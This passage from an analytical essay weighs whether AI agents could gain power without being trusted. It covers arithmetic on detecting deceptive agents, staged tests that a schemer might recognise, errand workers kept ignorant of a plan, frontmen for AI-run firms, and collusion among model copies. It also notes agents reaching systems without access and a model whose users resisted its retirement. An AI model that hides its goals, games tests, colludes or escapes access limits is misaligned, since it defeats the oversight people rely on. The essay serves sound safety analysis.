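Some invented figures show what a trial can and cannot reveal. Suppose that 89% of agents are honest and never fail, 10% are careless and fail at 1% of tasks, and 1% are deceptive and work perfectly until a betrayal would pay. An employer gives one agent 500 tasks and sees no failures. A careless agent would manage this with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.66%, while the other two kinds would always manage it. The chance that the agent is deceptive is now

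0.01 / (0.89 + 0.10 × 0.0066 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1%

The table also covers an employer who notices only one failure in ten.

| Kind of agent | Before the trial | After 500 clean tasks | After 500 apparently clean tasks, if the employer notices one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89% | 98.8% | 92.6% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.07% | 6.3% |
| Deceptive | 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

A clean record almost rules out carelessness if the employer notices failures, but it is no evidence against deception. The share of agents that are deceptive rises slightly because the careless ones have dropped out. Another 5,000 clean tasks would leave that share at 1.1%.

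If the employer misses most failures, the AI's record does little to rule out even carelessness. Jones and colleagues found something similar with real people. When participants learned the right answers after each conversation, they followed always-right AI advisers 67% of the time and always-wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong advisers persuaded participants 48% of the time.

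The hiring rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent's output on an important job is worth 110 and a person's is worth 100, so the employer can accept an expected loss of up to 10. If the chance of betrayal is 1.1%, the employer should not give the agent any job where a betrayal would cause a loss of more than about 900. With the same agent and the same record, an employer who forgot that deceptive agents exist would see only a tiny chance of carelessness and would accept a possible loss of about 1.4 million.

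The 1% is made up, and a real schemer might be careless too, or might misjudge when to act and get caught. If the true share is one in a million, employers can mostly ignore it, but they can't learn the share by counting successful tasks.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page by Grace, Young and Hart, quotes a scenario from Richard Ngo that shows where such trust could lead. AI systems convince people that it is safe to use them widely, and people delegate more and more important decisions to them until the systems effectively control large companies, without needing to own anything. Grace, Young and Hart reply that people do not generally lose power by having software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. This is true of ordinary software, which has no goals of its own to hide, but an AI system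 might have such goals.

### Can people catch a deceptive system?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test powerful models for it, and they can keep looking after release. Better AI makes deception easier both to carry out and to detect, and defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals. Financial controls, security measures and human approval can also limit what a deceptive system does, even if it goes undetected.

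This is a good answer to the arithmetic, which assumed that employers see only finished work. An employer who could look inside an agent, or tempt it, would have evidence that distinguishes honest agents from deceptive ones. Suppose that developers stage opportunities for betrayal, and that a deceptive agent has a one-in-five chance of taking each one. The chance that it resists 20 in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If an agent passes all 20 after its 500 clean tasks, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 1.1% to about 0.013%.

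But if a deceptive agent can recognise a staged opportunity, it will pass every test and the figure will stay at 1.1%. The 20 tests are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent that sees through one will probably see through others like it. Much therefore depends on whether models can tell when they are being tested, and whether they then behave differently. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. This makes a deceptive agent less speculative, although what has been seen falls well short of a system that behaves well for months in order to gain power. The deception people have caught is also probably the kind that is easier to catch. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that alignment would be comparatively easy if developers only had to train away misbehaviour that tests easily reveal.

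Automated detection has trouble with harm when each step looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 invented conversations from the early stages of a romance scam. None of the three correctly identified a single scam, because the messages were friendly and supportive. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a separate set of tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. These filters check only what a system writes, so the result doesn't show that examining a model's internals would fail too. But an employer who relies on monitoring an agent's output has the same problem, since a deceptive agent would do good work until it acted against the employer.

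## Could an AI gain power without being trusted?

An AI system that nobody would hire or elect might still get things done through people, companies or other AI systems. It might also gain influence because anyone who refuses to use it loses ground to competitors who do. Nearly all of these routes require somebody's trust, though often not that of the people with the most to lose.

### People who run errands for agents

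RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. The agent sought this help itself, but presumably for a purpose the organisers shared.

Much of the demand on the site may come from people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 204 came through the web page and 99 through software channels that agents can use. People can also use those channels, and agents can use the web page, so neither figure shows how many tasks agents posted. One account that appeared to belong to a coding assistant was hiring people for parts of its work, but a human may have been in charge of it.

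Workers could not tell who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used software channels. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose, and some tasks involved fake accounts, impersonation or reconnaissance. The tasks still drew 50,953 applications, at a median pay of $25, which suggests that many people will apply to work for an employer they know nothing about.

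Actual work was much scarcer. Only 37 tasks were marked as complete, and 35 of those had no recorded worker. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

A worker doesn't have to trust an agent if the site holds the payment until the job is done. But the worker must trust the site, the site must accept the agent's account, and someone must supply the money, since the agent has none of its own. Any of them can refuse. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the tasks, with one false alarm. The site had no such screening. The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling these ones.

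*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that agents could commit physical crimes through hired workers, and that responsibility would be spread along the chain from user to agent to worker. Keeping the workers ignorant would make such a plan easier to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs 20 people who understand it, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The plan stays secret with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each worker instead sees only an innocent errand and has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, a plan with 1,000 workers has about the same chance of staying secret (0.999^1000, or about 37%).

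But people who don't know about a plan have no loyalty to it. They stop when the pay stops, and they will do only what looks innocent. The people running a site that handles all 1,000 errands can also see a pattern that no single worker sees. Errands could help an AI system that already had a good plan and a source of money, but they are a poor substitute for a position of authority.

### Users who campaign for a chatbot

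People who love a chatbot may help it without being paid. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Many users valued their relationship with the model, but they also argued that its replacement was inadequate and that OpenAI had treated them unreasonably.

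OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It still retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) reported soon afterwards that a petition to bring it back had almost 21,000 signatures.

Users organised this campaign themselves, without the AI having to seek their help, but that is not entirely reassuring. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Training that rewards pleasing replies might produce this loyalty without the model planning it.

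The campaign also shows how trust from one group can make up for distrust from another. Wu reports that while GPT-4o was back in service, a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. That was one employee's opinion, but even a company that shared it would have had to weigh it against the anger of paying customers. In the earlier rule for withdrawing access, attached users increase C, the cost of doing without the system.

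Users who were attached to GPT-4o kept it available for about six more months. They could not run the model themselves, and they wanted it to stay as it was. A misaligned system that relied on such people would have to remain the companion they liked, which would restrict what else it could do. It would be in a stronger position if its admirers included the people who controlled its servers.

### Leaders who follow advice

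A political leader who did whatever an AI system advised would give it far more power than a hired worker could. Only the leader would have to trust the system, because the public would be trusting the leader. AI systems have much less influence in the known cases. Officials consult chatbots, and Albania plans to have its AI system Diella help assess bids for public contracts, but people still make the final decisions.

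*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes a possible future in which almost every country still requires company directors to be human, and several require human officers too, but the people in those jobs increasingly let AI systems do much or all of the work. The systems don't have to seek this role, because busy people offer it to them.

Leaders, however, have their own interest in staying in office. They also hear from rivals and staff, and they can consult a second AI system. If an AI system's advice loses elections, the leader it advises will soon be out of office and the system will lose its influence. A system that gives excellent advice for years is a harder case, because the leader would have good reason to keep following it and perhaps also to hide how much they rely on it.

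### Companies without people

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that software might control a company that has no people in it. A limited liability company is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. Its founder and only member could write an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a particular piece of software determines, and then leave. A court would only have to enforce the agreement, without recognising the software as a person.

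One difficulty is that many US states dissolve a company that goes without members for a set period (90 days in a widely used model law). Bayern treats this rule as a default that the founder's agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that legislators never meant to allow companies without members, and that courts should not read the statutes as allowing them.

Even if Bayern is right, the company would need other people's cooperation. A bank would have to open an account for it, and banks usually ask who controls a company. Suppliers and customers would have to do business with it. A legislature could also close the loophole. The Ohio bill, for example, would bar AI systems from managing companies.

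Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run*, thinks such laws would be easy to evade, since a human frontman could sign the paperwork while AI systems made the decisions. Byrnes seems right about enforcement. On the site of its investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman already mentions an AI-managed laundromat among its experiments, and an inspector might struggle to tell who really runs a business like that.

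A frontman who owns a company on paper for an AI system has better opportunities to cheat than most human proxies. The frontman could empty the company's account, sell the company or tell the police, and the AI system could not sue. It would have to keep the frontman happy, or too frightened to betray it. Paying well would probably work for a while, since it would give the frontman a strong reason not to ask questions.

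### AI systems that trust each other

One commenter on Grace's essay replied that the trust problem goes away once AI systems can start their own companies. They would then need to trust only each other, which might mean trusting copies of themselves. The commenter also expected that if groups of humans are more powerful than individuals, groups of AI systems will be too.

This is a serious reply to Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob, which assumes that AI systems must draw on what human society has built. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that people underestimate the collective advantages of workers that can be copied and merged, although it puts only 25% confidence in its picture of such firms. A large enough group of these workers might build its own knowledge and institutions, but it would still need electricity, chips and land, nearly all of which humans would own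 at first. So trust among AI systems could replace human trust inside their companies long before they could do without the trust of human trading partners.

It is also unclear how far AI systems could trust each other. A commenter on Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein's reply to Grace compared AI takeover to a military coup. Weapons have made soldiers far more powerful than civilians, but no single soldier can take over even a small city. A coup needs many soldiers, and coups often fail because the plotters can't rely on one another, since someone willing to break a promise to the government may also break one to the other plotters.

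Copies of one model may be better at keeping a plan secret than plotters who decide independently. If each of the 20 plotters has a 5% chance of reporting the plan and they decide independently, it stays secret 36% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, it stays secret 95% of the time, because their 20 decisions amount to one.

The similarity between copies also helps investigators. A developer who invites one copy to join a staged plot learns something about all of them, unless the copy recognises the test. Copies with different instructions and information may also make different decisions, and a developer can use a different model to monitor them. The commenter added that making AI systems more cooperative could help or hurt, presumably because a system that reliably keeps its promises to people may also keep them to other AI systems.

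One of the two authors agreed that their response had not dealt with this well. The author still expected collusion to become "pretty likely at some point", but was not sure it was the most important disagreement, since people might lose control even if AI systems were bad at working together.

### Competition without trust

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could gain power without being trusted, even if no AI system seeks power or asks for standing. In this account, economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on changing laws and public opinion.

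Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to competitors that hand more decisions to AI. If so, the employers Grace describes, who turn down agents they distrust, would be at a disadvantage.

In the first hiring example, an agent produced 110 but had a 2% chance of a failure costing 1,000, so an employer did better on average by keeping a person who produced 100. Suppose one cautious firm keeps its person while 50 rivals hire agents. On average, 49 of the rivals produce 110 and one has a failure. The cautious firm's choice has the higher expected value, but the firm falls behind 49 of its 50 rivals. If each rival faces the same risk every year, about two thirds of them will still have had no failure after 20 years. Investors who judge by recent results may close the cautious firm long before then.

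Rules that apply to every firm could prevent this. For example, if all firms had to insure against such failures and insurers charged the expected loss of 20 a year, hiring the agent would immediately become unprofitable. But insurers would need a good estimate of the risk, which is hard to get for failures of a kind that has not happened yet. Countries also compete with one another, and insurers cannot force a rival government to buy a policy.

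*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the process would disempower everyone. If AI systems earn no wages, their income goes to their owners, so humans as a group stay rich even though most lose their jobs. Grace makes the same point about pay against a different argument. More likely, a small number of owners and officials would gain extreme power. The paper sees no reason why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. It guesses that all humans losing control despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

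This answer is convincing about ownership, but it depends heavily on AI systems being aligned. If a misaligned system manages an owner's investments, the owner is rich only on paper, and the system's advice may not be truthful. The critic accepts that the danger is more plausible if AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Employers would then be right to distrust their agents, but competition could make them use the agents anyway.

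### Does distrust only buy time?

A capable enough system might be able to gain power without anyone's cooperation. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its agents had reached systems that nobody had given them access to. These incidents were far from a takeover, but they show that refusing an AI system access does not always keep it out.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) base their general reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* on AI capability. Grace asked whether a system somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower humanity. They answer that developers will not stop at that level. People want some things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases, and competition makes other goals harder. For example, once one party uses a powerful AI system to win elections, the other party needs a system that can beat it. They expect that people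 will eventually want results harder to achieve than disempowering humanity, and will build systems that can achieve them.

Jenner and Treutlein do not answer Grace's passage on trust separately, because they think this reply covers her whole section on whether AI could overpower humans. They also say they are asking whether humanity will ever reach safety, not when the danger will arrive. On their view, even if the trust objection is entirely correct about the first generations of AI agents, a lack of trust may only postpone the problem.

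The commenter who raised coups replied that the ability needed for a takeover changes over time. An AI system that could take over the world of 2022 might fail in a later world with better methods of control and other AI systems guarding against a takeover. Another commenter observed that humanity does not need perfect safety if the yearly risk falls fast enough. One author agreed that this was a weakness in their post.

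The value of a delay therefore depends on what happens during it. Suppose the yearly risk of takeover starts at 2% and safety research halves it every five years. The total risk over all future years is then about 18%. If distrust postpones the danger by ten years while research continues at the same pace, the yearly risk starts at 0.5% and the total falls to about 5%. If research makes no progress during the delay, the total is still 18%, though people have had ten more years. If AI systems become so much more capable in the meantime that the yearly risk starts at 4%, the total rises to about 33%.

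Distrust should cause a useful delay, because people would put off giving AI systems power while still building them. In the meantime, people can study capable agents in work where failures do limited damage. Jenner and Treutlein are less hopeful about learning by trial and error, since methods that work on weaker systems might fail suddenly on stronger ones, and a deceptive system would hide the failures people most need to see.

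In the comments, one of them also expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. The author thought the disagreement depended on whether AI systems can reliably help people supervise other AI systems. If they can, the time is worth a lot, but people would have to trust the AI systems doing the supervising.
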